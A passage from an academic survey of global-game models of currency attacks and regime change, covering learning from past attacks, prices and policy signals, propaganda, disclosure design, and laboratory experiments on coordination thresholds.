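With c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.69 when b is 0.5 and 0.84 when b is 1. If only half of the speculators hold the belief with b = 1, the threshold is 0.67. A speculator who thinks others see the regime as stronger than it is, with b = −0.5, has a threshold of 0.31.

The belief that others' signals are biased can have a larger effect when signals are more accurate. Suppose speculators think the others' signals are too low by 0.01. This raises the signal cutoff from 0.50 to 0.54 if signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 0.84 if the standard deviation is 0.01. A common prior, by contrast, loses its influence as signals become more accurate.

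The comparison assumes that the suspected bias stays the same while signals improve. If people learn about one another and the bias shrinks in proportion to the noise, its effect stays constant instead of growing. Izmalkov and Yildiz warn economists not to conclude that sentiments no longer matter just because biases have become small. Their theory doesn't explain where sentiments come from, so it can account for almost any threshold unless somebody measures q separately. They point out that a researcher could do this by asking people how likely others are to be more optimistic. Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* adds sentiments to the model to explain laboratory behavior that the common-prior theory doesn't predict.

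### A prior with no values below zero

A normal prior always leaves some chance that a regime is too weak to survive or too strong to fall, but other distributions need not. In *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, Vasconcelos and Touri (2025) study a Gamma prior, which has only positive values and can take many shapes. They were motivated by quorum sensing, in which bacteria release signal molecules and start a group activity, such as producing light, depending on how many molecules they detect.

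The unknown state X is the density of the colony. Each cell's signal is the number of molecules it counts, which has a Poisson distribution with mean λX, so signals are whole numbers and their variance equals their mean. A cell that activates gets a payoff of g times the share of cells that activate, minus X to the power p. If p is positive, the subtracted term grows with density, so cells activate at low counts, much as speculators attack at low signals. This is not a regime-change game, because the payoff from activating grows smoothly with participation.

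Vasconcelos and Touri prove that an equilibrium in which each cell activates up to some threshold count exists if g is large enough. When the prior is a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate m, the cost is X itself and the colony is very large, the condition is

g > (m + 2λ)/(m + λ)².

With m = 1 and λ = 5, the gain g must exceed 11/36, or about 0.31. For a cell that has counted no molecules, the expected cost of activating is 1/6, and the probability that another cell has also counted none is 6/11. If only cells with zero counts activate, activating is worth 6g/11 − 1/6, which is positive when g exceeds 11/36.

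They then search for the threshold with a potential function, whose maximum is an equilibrium. With these parameters, the threshold count is 1 when g is 1, 5 when g is 2 and 10 when g is 3. Cells that assumed everyone else would participate would activate up to counts of 5, 11 and 17, so doubt about the others lowers the threshold considerably.

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it may not be unique. When g is 2, threshold counts of 4, 5 and 6 are all equilibria in a very large colony. This is possible because counts are whole numbers, so a cell one step above the threshold can strictly prefer to stay inactive while a cell at the threshold strictly prefers to activate. There is also an equilibrium in which no cell activates, because a cell that activates alone gains almost nothing and always expects a positive cost. Under the Gamma prior, there are no states in which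 activating is better whatever other cells do, so elimination of dominated strategies can't start from such states, as it does in the attack game.

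## How past attacks, prices and defenders change beliefs about fundamentals

The static attack game takes the prior as given. In a currency market, traders keep updating their beliefs as they see which pegs have survived, how prices move and what central banks do. Because the traders' own decisions help produce this information, it can change the number of equilibria as well as the threshold.

### Surviving an attack

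Angeletos and colleagues let agents play the attack game repeatedly until the regime falls. The regime's strength θ never changes, but each agent gets a new private signal every period, so the precision β of an agent's accumulated private information keeps growing. Agents see only whether the regime is still standing, not how many others attacked in the past.

The first period is the same as the static game, and regimes with θ up to some threshold θ₁ fall. If the regime survives into the second period, it is common knowledge that θ is above θ₁, which cuts off the lower end of the prior. Since θ₁ is above zero, even agents with very low signals know that the regime won't fall without an attack. Attacking is therefore no longer a dominant strategy for anyone, so there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again.

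There may also be an equilibrium with a second attack. Let m be an agent's estimate of θ from the prior and private signals, before taking survival into account. If a second attack would bring down regimes up to θ₂, the agent expects it to succeed with probability

1 − Φ(√(α + β)(m − θ₂)) / Φ(√(α + β)(m − θ₁)).

The numerator is the probability the agent would assign to θ being above θ₂ without the news of survival, and the denominator is the same probability for θ₁. Because the denominator is below 1, the news lowers the attack's chance of success at every signal.

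If agents receive no new signals, the regime's survival rules out a second attack. Such an attack would have to bring down regimes stronger than θ₁, since weaker ones have already fallen. But in the first period, the marginal attacker's chance of success was c at the threshold θ₁ and below c at any higher threshold. Survival lowers that chance further, so no higher threshold can be an equilibrium.

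New private signals can make an attack possible again. Accurate signals weaken the effect of the regime's survival on beliefs, because an agent whose signals indicate that θ is close to 0.46 learns little from survival showing that it is above 0.37. Accurate signals also make agents rely less on the prior mean. As in the static game, relying less on the mean encourages attacks if it is high and discourages them if it is low.

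For the group with a prior mean of 0.7, with c = 0.5, α = 4 and signal errors of 0.25 in the first period, the first threshold is 0.371. If each later period brings another signal of the same quality, no attack is possible from period 2 to period 24. In period 25, when the error in an agent's combined signals has fallen to 0.05, an attack that would bring down regimes with fundamentals up to 0.465 becomes possible but not certain. If agents wait until period 100, they can bring down regimes with fundamentals up to 0.49. If the later signals were ten times as precise, an attack would become possible again in period 4.

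In the group with a prior mean of 0.3, the first threshold is 0.629 and there is never a second attack. As signals accumulate, the threshold of the static game falls toward 1 − c = 0.5, but regimes that weak have already fallen. Groups with a poor reputation therefore face one large attack, after which the survivors are safe, while groups with a good reputation can face repeated attacks.

### What strength predicts

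Angeletos and colleagues conclude that fundamentals may determine a regime's fate but not the timing or number of attacks. In the group with a mean of 0.7, regimes up to 0.371 fall at once. Regimes above 0.5 survive in every equilibrium in which agents with lower signals are more inclined to attack, although agents may attack them any number of times. But fundamentals do not settle the fate of a regime of strength 0.45, which falls in period 25 if agents attack then and survives forever if they never attack again. The prediction is still sharper than under common knowledge, where every regime between 0 and 1 could either fall or survive.

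The theory also predicts that periods of calm, when no attack is possible, alternate with periods of distress, when an attack may or may not come. A more aggressive attack that fails leads to a longer calm, because surviving it is better evidence that the regime is strong. The krona's fall two months after it survived its first attack fits this pattern. But the Riksbank had cut its overnight rate in the meantime, and a lower cost of attacking can end a calm period without any new information.

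A central bank can delay the next attack by raising the cost of attacking, but the required cost rises as speculators learn more. In the example, a cost just above 0.50 prevents an attack in period 25, but by period 100 the bank needs about 0.55. Only a cost of about 0.63 would rule out further attacks permanently. Angeletos and colleagues point out that the necessary measures may eventually become too expensive, so a defense may only postpone a crisis.

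Several extensions relax the model's assumptions. If agents also see public news in each period, there are always several equilibria, because bad enough news makes an attack possible in any period. If they learn roughly how large a failed attack was, another may follow immediately, since that size can reveal that the regime is weak. The model also assumes that the regime's strength never changes. If hidden shocks can change it, a regime that survived yesterday may be doomed today, and agents with very low signals may again attack regardless of what others do. This can restore a single equilibrium when private signals are very precise, but small shocks leave equilibria close to the original ones. The model therefore fits a lasting, hidden quality, such as a government's resolve, better than something that changes quickly, such as its reserves.

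### When another regime falls

Agents can also learn from the fate of other regimes. In *Falling Dominoes* (Chen and Suen, 2014), people are unsure how hard it is to topple a regime of a given strength. It takes a larger attack in a "tranquil" world than in a "frantic" one. The citizens of each country see what happened in other countries and then decide once whether to attack, while their government decides whether to pay for a defense.

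Suppose everyone is 99 percent sure that the world is tranquil, and that attacks succeed 1 percent of the time in a tranquil world and 50 percent of the time in a frantic one. By Bayes' rule, one successful attack in another country lowers their confidence to 66 percent. If attacks succeeded 40 percent of the time even in a tranquil world, the same event would lower it only to 98.8 percent. Crises therefore spread because they are rare in tranquil times, and they can spread between countries whose strengths are unrelated.

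Citizens then attack more readily because success seems more likely and they expect others to think so too. Some governments also stop defending themselves. A government that could hold out only in a tranquil world defends itself if its confidence in that world, times the value of survival, is at least the cost of defense. If survival is worth 1 and defense costs 0.8, it defends itself at 99 percent confidence and gives up at 66 percent. If the world really is tranquil, later failed attacks slowly restore confidence. With the success rates fixed as above, six failures in a row would be enough, although in the full model the rates change with people's beliefs.

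Chen and Suen cite a data set covering 20 industrial economies from 1959 to 1993, in which only 77 of 2,800 observations were currency crises. An attack on one currency made attacks on others more likely, even after controlling for many economic variables. They also find that revolutions since 1970 cluster in three waves: the collapse of communism, the "color revolutions" and the Arab Spring. Clustering could also come from shared shocks, such as the Soviet Union's withdrawal of support from governments in Eastern Europe. A survey of currency traders after the 1992–93 crisis provides more direct evidence of contagion. More than 90 percent agreed that the crisis had been contagious, and 77 percent of those attributed this to markets having "tasted blood".

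### Prices as public signals

During a crisis, traders also watch prices, which depend on what other traders know. In the months before Argentina's 2001–02 crisis, newspapers and investor reports followed the steady fall in bank deposits and in the forward value of the peso.

Angeletos and Werning add a financial market to the attack game. Agents have a flat prior over the fundamental θ and private signals with precision β. Before deciding whether to attack, they trade an asset that will pay θ. The asset's supply varies randomly and independently of θ, with standard deviation s, so its price p doesn't reveal θ exactly.

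1. An agent with risk aversion γ buys an amount equal to (expected payoff − price) / (γ × variance of the payoff). Better-informed agents face less variance and therefore trade larger amounts.
2. Agents also learn from the price, and when this is taken into account their total demand is (β/γ)(θ − p).
3. The price equates this demand with the random supply, so p equals θ plus an error with a standard deviation of γs/β.

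The price is therefore a public signal with precision

**α = β² / (γs)².**

If private signals become twice as precise, the price becomes four times as precise. Uniqueness requires β to be at least α²/(2π), and α² grows with the fourth power of β. The condition therefore fails once private signals are accurate enough, and the equilibrium is unique only if β³ is at most 2π(γs)⁴. (The 2004 working paper's Proposition 2 has γ on the wrong side of the inequality, but its own formula for the price gives this condition.)

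The table uses γs = 8, which gives α = 4 and β = 16 in the first row, as in the earlier examples.

| Standard deviation of private errors | β | Standard deviation of price errors | α | β needed for uniqueness | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.5 | Unique |
| 0.20 | 25 | 0.32 | 9.8 | 15 | Unique |
| 0.15 | 44 | 0.18 | 31 | 152 | Several possible |
| 0.125 | 64 | 0.125 | 64 | 652 | Several possible |

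With c = 0.5 and private errors of 0.125, there are three thresholds whenever the price is between about 0.25 and 0.75. If θ is 0.5, the price falls in that range about 95 percent of the time.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, better private information can make outcomes more sensitive to random trades. A one-standard-deviation increase in the asset's supply lowers its price and raises the regime threshold from 0.50 to 0.69 when private errors are 0.25, and to 0.73 when they are 0.20.

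The result depends on how agents trade. Angeletos and Werning also consider risk-neutral agents whose transaction costs rise with the square of the amount traded. These agents don't trade much more when their information becomes more accurate, so the precision of the price levels off. Very accurate private signals then restore a unique equilibrium, as in Morris and Shin's model. The number of equilibria in a currency market may therefore depend on how much money well-informed traders are able and willing to risk.

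If the asset's payoff depends on the size of the attack instead of on θ, several prices can clear the market, even though each agent has only one best action given the price and their own signal. Agents take a higher price as a sign of a smaller attack and a larger payoff, so demand can rise enough for the market to clear at that price.

Agents might also learn about each other without a market. Angeletos and Werning get similar results when everyone sees a noisy public signal of how many others are attacking. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019), agents get private signals of each other's actions. Several equilibria exist if these signals are precise enough, even though they might seem to be just another source of private information about θ.

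### Defense as a signal

A central bank that raises interest rates makes attacks more expensive but may also reveal that it is worried. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models this with a policy maker who knows θ and chooses the cost of attacking, r, before the agents act. Agents see r and their private signals of θ. If the regime survives, the policy maker gains the regime's strength minus the size of the attack, θ − A. Raising r lowers the policy maker's payoff whether or not the regime survives.

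Suppose that r is normally 0.5, that raising it lowers the policy maker's payoff by the amount of the increase, and that private signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ. If r never changed, regimes with θ up to 0.5 would fall. One equilibrium has the same outcome, because agents ignore the policy maker's choice of r and so no policy maker gains by raising it.

In another equilibrium, agents hold back if they see r rise to 0.7.

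- **Regimes below 0.2** do nothing and fall, because survival is worth less to them than the 0.2 it would cost to raise r.
- **Regimes between 0.2 and 0.32** raise r to 0.7, and nobody attacks them.
- **Regimes above 0.32** do nothing. At most 20 percent of agents attack them, which costs them less than raising r would.

Agents who see r = 0.7 know that θ is at least 0.2, so they expect the regime to survive if the others stay out. Agents who see r = 0.5 know that the regime is either very weak or fairly strong, and they attack only if their signal is below 0.26. The threshold for θ is 0.2, lower than the 0.3 it would be with a fixed cost of 0.7.

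A similar equilibrium exists for any level of r between 0.5 and 1 that agents might regard as reassuring, with the threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap because the market's expectations determine which policy the policy maker has to choose. Multiple equilibria require both signaling and coordination. With a single large attacker, or a policy that revealed nothing, only one outcome would remain as the noise vanished. Multiple equilibria remain if each agent observes r with a small private error.

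Under the theory, traders can interpret similar moves in opposite ways, which might explain why the British and Swedish rate increases of September 1992 had such different results. The difference could also come from the Swedish increase being much larger or the krona being stronger, and the two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, Lukyanov (2025) finds that if private signals are accurate, policy makers are never better off in equilibria where reassurance requires a higher r. In the example, if agents need to see an r of 0.8 instead of 0.7, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the regimes that intervene bear a higher cost. If private signals are very inaccurate, with errors of up to 0.5 or more in the example, regimes strong enough not to intervene benefit because they face smaller attacks. Lukyanov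 explains the harm to weaker regimes partly as a "signal of fear" that invites attacks. But in the formal equilibrium nobody attacks a regime that has raised r to the expected level, so the harm comes from the cost of raising it.

### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

A theory with a continuum of equilibria can still make predictions if some things are true in all of them. In *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria*, Angeletos and Pavan (2012) rule out strategies step by step, much as in the elimination argument for the standard global game. Here, though, agents' beliefs depend on the policy maker's strategy, so each step narrows the possible behavior of both the agents and the policy maker. Angeletos and Pavan then suppose that a random event selects the equilibrium and ask what an outside observer who can't see the event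 should expect. Four predictions hold regardless of how the event selects the equilibrium.

- Weaker regimes are more likely to fall.
- Policy makers intervene only if their regime is neither very weak nor very strong.
- Intervention becomes rare as agents' private signals become accurate. In the example, the regimes that intervene lie between 0.2 and 0.32 when signal errors are up to 0.1, but between 0.2 and 0.212 when errors are up to 0.01.
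- A policy maker who commits to one policy before learning θ can guarantee a unique equilibrium. Only those who expect to be strong might want this, because weak regimes always benefit from being able to intervene.

If θ were common knowledge, none of these predictions would hold, because almost any outcome would be possible. The predictions also imply that comparing countries that raised interest rates with those that didn't is misleading, because the second group includes both the strongest and the weakest countries.

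### Hidden defense

*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) proves that a defense can create several equilibria even when nobody sees it and it therefore can't signal anything. The model adds a large investor who wants the peg to survive. This investor gets a private signal of θ and decides whether to pay for a defense at the same time as the speculators decide whether to attack. The defense offsets a fixed amount of selling, λ, so a defended peg falls if A − λ is at least θ.

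Defending is worthwhile only if it is likely to change the outcome. The defender therefore acts after intermediate signals, when the peg is neither beyond saving nor safe without a defense. If speculators are cautious, the defender acts over a wide range of these signals, which reduces the speculators' chance of success and justifies their caution. If they are more aggressive, the defender may not act at all, which justifies their aggression.

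Lukyanov and Yosifov give a computer-assisted proof that one set of parameters has exactly three equilibria in which every speculator attacks when their signal falls below the same cutoff. For these parameters, λ is 0.8, the defense costs 0.71, attacking costs 0.919 and the prior is almost flat.

| Speculators' signal cutoff | Signals at which the defender acts | Threshold without defense | Threshold with defense |
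| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.94 | −0.49 to −0.13 | 0.004 | −0.62 |
| −0.56 | −0.24 to −0.16 | 0.044 | −0.44 |
| −0.41 | Never | 0.081 | Not applicable |

In the static game without a defender, a prior this wide would guarantee a unique equilibrium. Adding a defender allows several equilibria again without adding public information, because it gives the other speculators' caution a new way to affect each speculator's chance of success. If the defense cost 0.926 or more, the defender would never act and only one equilibrium would remain.

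The example is deliberately constructed, and its practical importance is unclear. Speculators attack only if they are about 92 percent sure of success, and only regimes with strengths between −0.62 and 0.08 can survive in one equilibrium and fall in another. The theorem still holds when the parameters change slightly, and Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that at least three equilibria exist whenever the defense costs between 0.70 and 0.72 and attacking costs between 0.909 and 0.929.

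### Propaganda

Instead of making attacks more expensive, a regime can try to look stronger than it is. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011), a regime can spend resources to shift every citizen's private signal upward. Citizens know that it may do this, yet propaganda still improves the regime's chances if signals are precise enough. Citizens can't subtract the bias because its size depends on θ, which they don't know. A high signal might come from a strong regime or from a weaker one that is exaggerating.

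The model has a unique equilibrium, unlike the model of visible policy moves. Edmond uses it to compare the quantity of information with its reliability, or how hard it is for the regime to bias. More information can help the regime, but more reliable information can hurt it. When these effects oppose each other, a percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage increase in quantity. A technology that raises both equally, as social media might, therefore reduces the regime's chances of survival. If a technology provides more information but makes it easier to control, as radio did for dictatorships in the early twentieth century, both changes help the regime.

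Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add an opposition leader who spreads counter-propaganda, and they assume that citizens take their signals at face value. Some citizens are partisans who attack regardless of their signals. If c is 0.5 and partisans make up 20 percent of the population, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Neither the government nor the opposition knows the number of partisans when deciding how much to spend.

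They find that a regime on the brink of collapse spends nothing on propaganda, while the opposition does spend. This is because the regime's gain from survival is θ − A, which is zero at the point of collapse, while the opposition wins a fixed prize if the regime falls. The result depends heavily on these payoffs. A dictator who faces prison after losing power gains a lot from surviving even narrowly, so he would have good reason to spend heavily at that point. Propaganda is also more effective here than it would be against the rational citizens in Edmond's model, because these citizens take it at face value.

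### Designing disclosure

A regulator can choose what to reveal without biasing the information it publishes, as when it runs a stress test on banks and publishes only some of the results. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) study a designer who commits to a disclosure rule in advance and assumes that agents will play the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. The best rule leads all agents to take the same action, so nobody is unsure what the others will do, but it doesn't reveal the fundamentals exactly. Under some conditions, the best rule is a pass/fail test.

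Passing a regulator's test has the same effect on beliefs as surviving an attack, because it cuts off the lower end of the prior. Take the group with a prior mean of 0.5, c = 0.5, α = 4 and β = 16. Without a test, the half of the group with strength up to 0.5 falls. Suppose the regulator passes every regime stronger than 0.1. The survival formula, with 0.1 in place of θ₁, then has no solution in which agents attack, so nobody attacks a regime that passes. Even if all the others fall, the chance of collapse is only 21 percent. A higher pass mark would fail more regimes for no benefit, and a mark below about 0.094 would make an attack on passing regimes possible again. The test works only if agents trust the regulator, who will be tempted to pass a regime with a strength of 0.05.

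A designer who can send different messages to different agents can do better than a public test. In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022), the best policy tells some agents the regime's true strength and tells others that it is slightly stronger. Agents can't tell whether the strength they hear is accurate or exaggerated, and if it is accurate, some others have heard a higher one. This doubt can stop agents from coordinating an attack even when no public signal would. But a regulator would need to keep the messages separate, which is difficult when traders talk to one another.

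A designer may need to reveal information only if an attack starts. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies agents who can change their actions only at random moments. The designer stays silent while enough of them choose its preferred action. If too many switch, the designer releases a public signal that will very likely make agents slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much less so. For instance, a signal might raise their confidence from 50 to 52 percent nine times out of ten and lower it to 32 percent otherwise, leaving the average at 50. The designer repeats such signals until agents are confident enough to prefer the desired action whatever the others do.

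Since agents foresee this, they expect others to return to the preferred action and so don't abandon it themselves. Koh and colleagues prove that this makes the designer's best equilibrium the only one. The designer also has no reason to break the promise, because even after the bad outcome of a signal, agents remain confident enough for the policy to keep working. Their extension to regime change requires some state in which attacking is a mistake whatever others do. It also assumes that agents can return to abstaining after an attack has begun, so it fits protests or the renewal of short-term loans better than a currency attack that is over within a day.

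## Laboratory tests with private and public signals

Researchers cannot observe what real speculators know about a regime or what they expect other speculators to do. In a laboratory, an experimenter draws θ from a distribution that the subjects know, sets how accurately each subject sees it, and records who attacks. The theory then predicts a specific threshold, and the subjects' behavior may differ from it.

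### Fifteen players and one peg

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, turned Morris and Shin's currency game into an experiment with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The students played in groups of 15, and the instructions never mentioned currencies or attacks. Each student chose between an option that paid a fixed amount and one, corresponding to attacking, that paid a prize if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise.

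The experimenters numbered the states of the economy so that high numbers meant weak regimes. The scale is reversed here to match the attack game, so θ is the share of the group that had to attack for an attack to succeed. Every θ between −0.17 and 1.17 was equally likely. A successful attacker earned 80 − 60θ points, so successful attacks earned more against weaker regimes, as in Iachan and Nenov's currency example. Abstaining earned 20 points in eight rounds of each session and 50 in the other eight. In each round, subjects made ten separate decisions and then learned θ, the number of attackers and their own earnings.

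In 13 sessions, all subjects saw θ exactly and knew that the others saw it too. In the other 12, each subject saw only a private signal, drawn uniformly from within 0.17 of θ. In four of the 25 sessions, the experimenters cut the number of attackers needed for an attack to succeed in each state of the economy by 40 percent.

Subjects behaved as if they had a sensible cutoff about 92 percent of the time, attacking the regimes that looked weaker and leaving the others alone. This share was about the same with common and private information. About 11 of 15 subjects behaved this way in the first round, and at least 13 in every group did in the last four rounds. This behavior is only weak evidence for the elimination argument, because a cutoff is also the best reply to opponents who choose at random.

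The table gives the average strength up to which attacks succeeded. The global-game solution is the limit that the threshold approaches as private noise vanishes. In the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is best for the attackers as a group, everyone attacks whenever a successful attack earns more than abstaining.

| Payoff from abstaining | Attackers needed | Global-game solution | Observed, private information | Observed, common information | Payoff-dominant equilibrium |
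| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Standard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 50 | Standard | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 40 percent fewer | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 40 percent fewer | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Common information moved every threshold slightly towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium. With the standard number of attackers, the difference is about 0.04, which raises by about 3 percentage points the chance that a randomly drawn regime falls. The theory's predictions were most accurate with private information and a payoff of 20 for abstaining, where the predicted signal cutoff was 0.64 and the average subject's was 0.63. When abstaining paid 50, the predicted cutoff was 0.23 and the average was 0.38, so subjects attacked much more than predicted.

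Higher payoffs from abstaining reduced attacks, but by less than the theory predicts. With common information and the standard number of attackers, the threshold fell from 0.66 to 0.45, while the global-game solution falls from 0.60 to 0.27. Requiring fewer attackers raised the share of states in which attacks succeeded from 62 to 79 percent when abstaining paid 20, but made almost no difference when abstaining paid 50. In the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the required number of attackers makes no difference at any payoff.

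If θ is common knowledge, abstaining pays 20 and the number of attackers is standard, the theory allows any threshold between about 0.07 and 1. The nine inexperienced groups in that treatment ended up with thresholds between 0.54 and 0.78. About three of them would have brought down a regime of strength 0.7 and the rest would not, so the outcome was indeterminate, but much less so than in the theory. Thresholds varied about as much between groups with private information. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) conclude in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* that attacks were about equally predictable with public and private information. This counts against the fear that public information makes markets erratic, at least in a game that people can repeat and learn.

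Subjects seem to have used simpler rules than those in the theory. Many wrote in a questionnaire that they attacked when the prize exceeded the safe payoff by some margin, such as 10 or 20 points, which they adjusted with experience. They also carried habits from the first half of the session to the second. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 brought down regimes about 0.08 stronger than groups that started with 20.

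The common-information results fit well with each subject believing that every other subject attacks independently with probability two thirds. This belief implies thresholds of 0.67, 0.47, 0.56 and 0.30 in the four rows of the table, and the observed thresholds were 0.66, 0.45, 0.53 and 0.28. However, Heinemann and colleagues chose the two thirds after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that this isn't a fair test.

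### Uncertainty about other people

When everyone knows θ, players are uncertain only about what the others will do. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004, journal version 2009) measured this uncertainty in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*. Each subject belonged to a group of 4, 7 or 10 and chose between a safe amount, ranging from €1.50 to €15, and €15 that they would receive only if at least a given number of group members also chose it. This is the attack game with a known θ, where c is the safe amount divided by 15. Subjects also chose between the same safe amounts and a lottery that paid €15 with probability two thirds. They made 40 decisions without feedback, and the computer picked one at random for payment.

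The results below are for groups of ten in Frankfurt. The last column gives the break-even cost for someone who thinks every possible number of other attackers is equally likely, which is also the global-game solution.

| Attackers needed out of 10 | Average cost up to which subjects attacked | Break-even cost with uniform beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

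Subjects responded to the number of attackers needed, but not strongly enough. When only a third of the others had to join, most underestimated the chance of success, and when two thirds or all of them had to, most overestimated it. Even at the lowest cost, 0.1, the chance that ten randomly chosen Frankfurt subjects would all attack was only 2 percent. The global-game solution was close to the best reply to the behavior of the others, so it worked better as advice than as a description of behavior.

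People who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the coordination games, and most thought a game that required a third of the others to join was safer than the lottery. Their choices were consistent with assigning a probability to the group's success, but not with deriving it from a probability for each person's choice. The two-thirds belief from the earlier experiment therefore looks more like a convenient summary than a description of how people think.

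The data also include a separate experiment in which 86 people played the games on paper at a Cologne meeting of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In 43 percent of the games, success or failure was predictable with an error below 5 percent without knowing whether the players came from Frankfurt, Barcelona or Cologne. In others, the place mattered a lot. When five of seven players had to attack at a cost of 0.5, the chance of success was 13 percent in Frankfurt, 68 percent in Cologne and 83 percent in Barcelona. Strength and cost were the same in all three places, so the difference must come from the players, including what they expected of one another.

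All these games treat the players alike, and in that case the global-game solution is the same as the best reply to a belief that every share of attackers is equally likely. The experiments therefore can't show whether subjects reason their way to an equilibrium or just hold that uniform belief. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games with unequal players, where the two predictions differ. The uniform belief predicted individual choices better than the global-game solution, which did poorly and even got the direction of some changes wrong. These results support the shortcut that Morris and Shin recommended more than the equilibrium theory behind it.

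### More accurate signals, more attacks

Szkup and Trevino varied how accurately subjects saw the regime's strength, θ. Their 202 students at New York University played in pairs, with the same partner for 50 rounds. θ had a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A regime with θ between 0 and 1 fell only if both players attacked. Attacking cost 18 tokens and success paid 100(1 − θ), so a joint attack was worthwhile for θ up to 0.82. The risk-dominant threshold was 0.64. In some sessions, subjects also reported their beliefs about θ and about their partner's action.

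| Standard deviation of signal errors | Predicted signal cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed cutoff when subjects reported beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (θ known) | Several equilibria | 0.78 | Not run |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The theory predicts higher cutoffs with noisier signals because of the prior. A subject who gets a noisy signal of 0.8, a strong regime, should suspect that the true value is closer to 0.5, where a successful attack pays 50 tokens. Subjects did roughly the opposite. They attacked most regimes that a joint attack could profitably bring down when their signals were nearly exact, but held back when the signals were noisy. When they knew θ exactly, more than 77 percent set their cutoff at the efficient level.

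Subjects gave the prior less weight than they should have. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the signal should get a weight of 0.86 in a subject's estimate of θ, but on average it got 0.93, which leaves the prior with half its proper weight. But Szkup and Trevino calculate that even subjects who ignored the prior completely should have had higher cutoffs when signals were noisier. The main discrepancy was in subjects' beliefs about their partners. With accurate signals, subjects thought their partner was more likely to attack than in equilibrium, and with inaccurate signals they thought an attack less likely. Szkup and Trevino call this optimism and pessimism, but the reported beliefs were close to what partners actually did.

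When signals were accurate, subjects set nearly efficient cutoffs even if they switched partners every round, which suggests that they didn't need to build trust over 50 rounds with the same person. Subjects with accurate signals earned about 34.5 tokens on average, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by playing the equilibrium.

Helland and colleagues found the same reversal in larger groups. They used the payoffs from the Frankfurt and Barcelona experiment, with 20 points for abstaining, and divided 160 students in Norway into groups of ten. Every θ between −0.33 and 1.33 was equally likely, and private signals fell within either 0.17 or 0.33 of it. Subjects played eight rounds of ten decisions. In theory, the noisier signals should raise the cutoff from 0.64 to 0.70, but the average cutoff in the first round was 0.72 with the more accurate signals and 0.62 with the noisier ones.

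With only eight groups per treatment, the evidence that noise lowers the cutoff is modest (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test), although the gap differs significantly from the predicted one. The evidence is more convincing alongside the Frankfurt and Barcelona sessions, where subjects who knew θ exactly were also more aggressive than those with private signals, although less noise should have made them more cautious. These results count against Heinemann and Illing's advice that a government can protect a peg by improving speculators' private information.

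Noise also affected the influence of irrelevant messages. In Heinemann and Moradi's experiment, subjects could pay a small fee to read a random message telling them which option to choose. The range of signals at which they might follow it was wider when private signals were very noisy, but about the same for accurate private signals and common information. Subjects expected about twice as many people to follow the message as actually did.

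### Do people reason only a few steps ahead?

The elimination argument took 23 rounds to get close to the threshold when signals fell within 0.1 of θ. Earlier experiments on other games, which Heinemann and colleagues cite, suggest that people rarely get beyond about three layers of beliefs about beliefs. Level-k models assume limited reasoning of this kind. A level-1 player assumes that the others follow some crude rule, a level-2 player assumes that the others are all level 1, and so on.

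Helland and colleagues show how such a model can reverse the effect of noise. Suppose level-1 players think that everyone else always attacks. They then attack nearly every regime worth attacking, with a cutoff of 0.99 when signals are accurate and 0.96 when they are noisy. Level-2 players know this, but also that others could see a signal that is too high and stay out. This matters more when signals are noisy, so their cutoff falls from 0.77 with accurate signals to 0.62 with noisy ones. Players who follow the full equilibrium barely change, with cutoffs of 0.46 with accurate signals and 0.47 with noisy ones.

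Helland and colleagues fitted this model to the first-round choices and estimate that 22 percent of their subjects were level 1, 56 percent level 2 and 22 percent equilibrium players. The average cutoffs for this mixture are 0.75 with accurate signals and 0.66 with noisy ones, a gap about as large as the one they observed. They also report that the economist Terri Kneeland fitted a level-k model to the Frankfurt and Barcelona data and found that it did better than the equilibrium.

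Those percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Helland and colleagues assume that subjects are fairly risk-averse, and without this assumption the model classifies 71 percent of them as equilibrium players. The model also treats most individual decisions as subject to error. The crude rule at the bottom of the hierarchy matters a lot too, because if level-1 players instead thought that every attack size was equally likely, they would behave as in the global-game solution. Szkup and Trevino found that level-k reasoning could explain their own data only if the levels changed with the accuracy of the signals, which they thought hard to justify.

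Limited reasoning is most plausible when subjects first play the game. In the Norwegian experiment, the cutoffs in the two treatments moved closer together over the eight rounds. In a simpler two-player game by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, where four rounds of elimination were enough to reach the equilibrium, subjects with private information converged to it.

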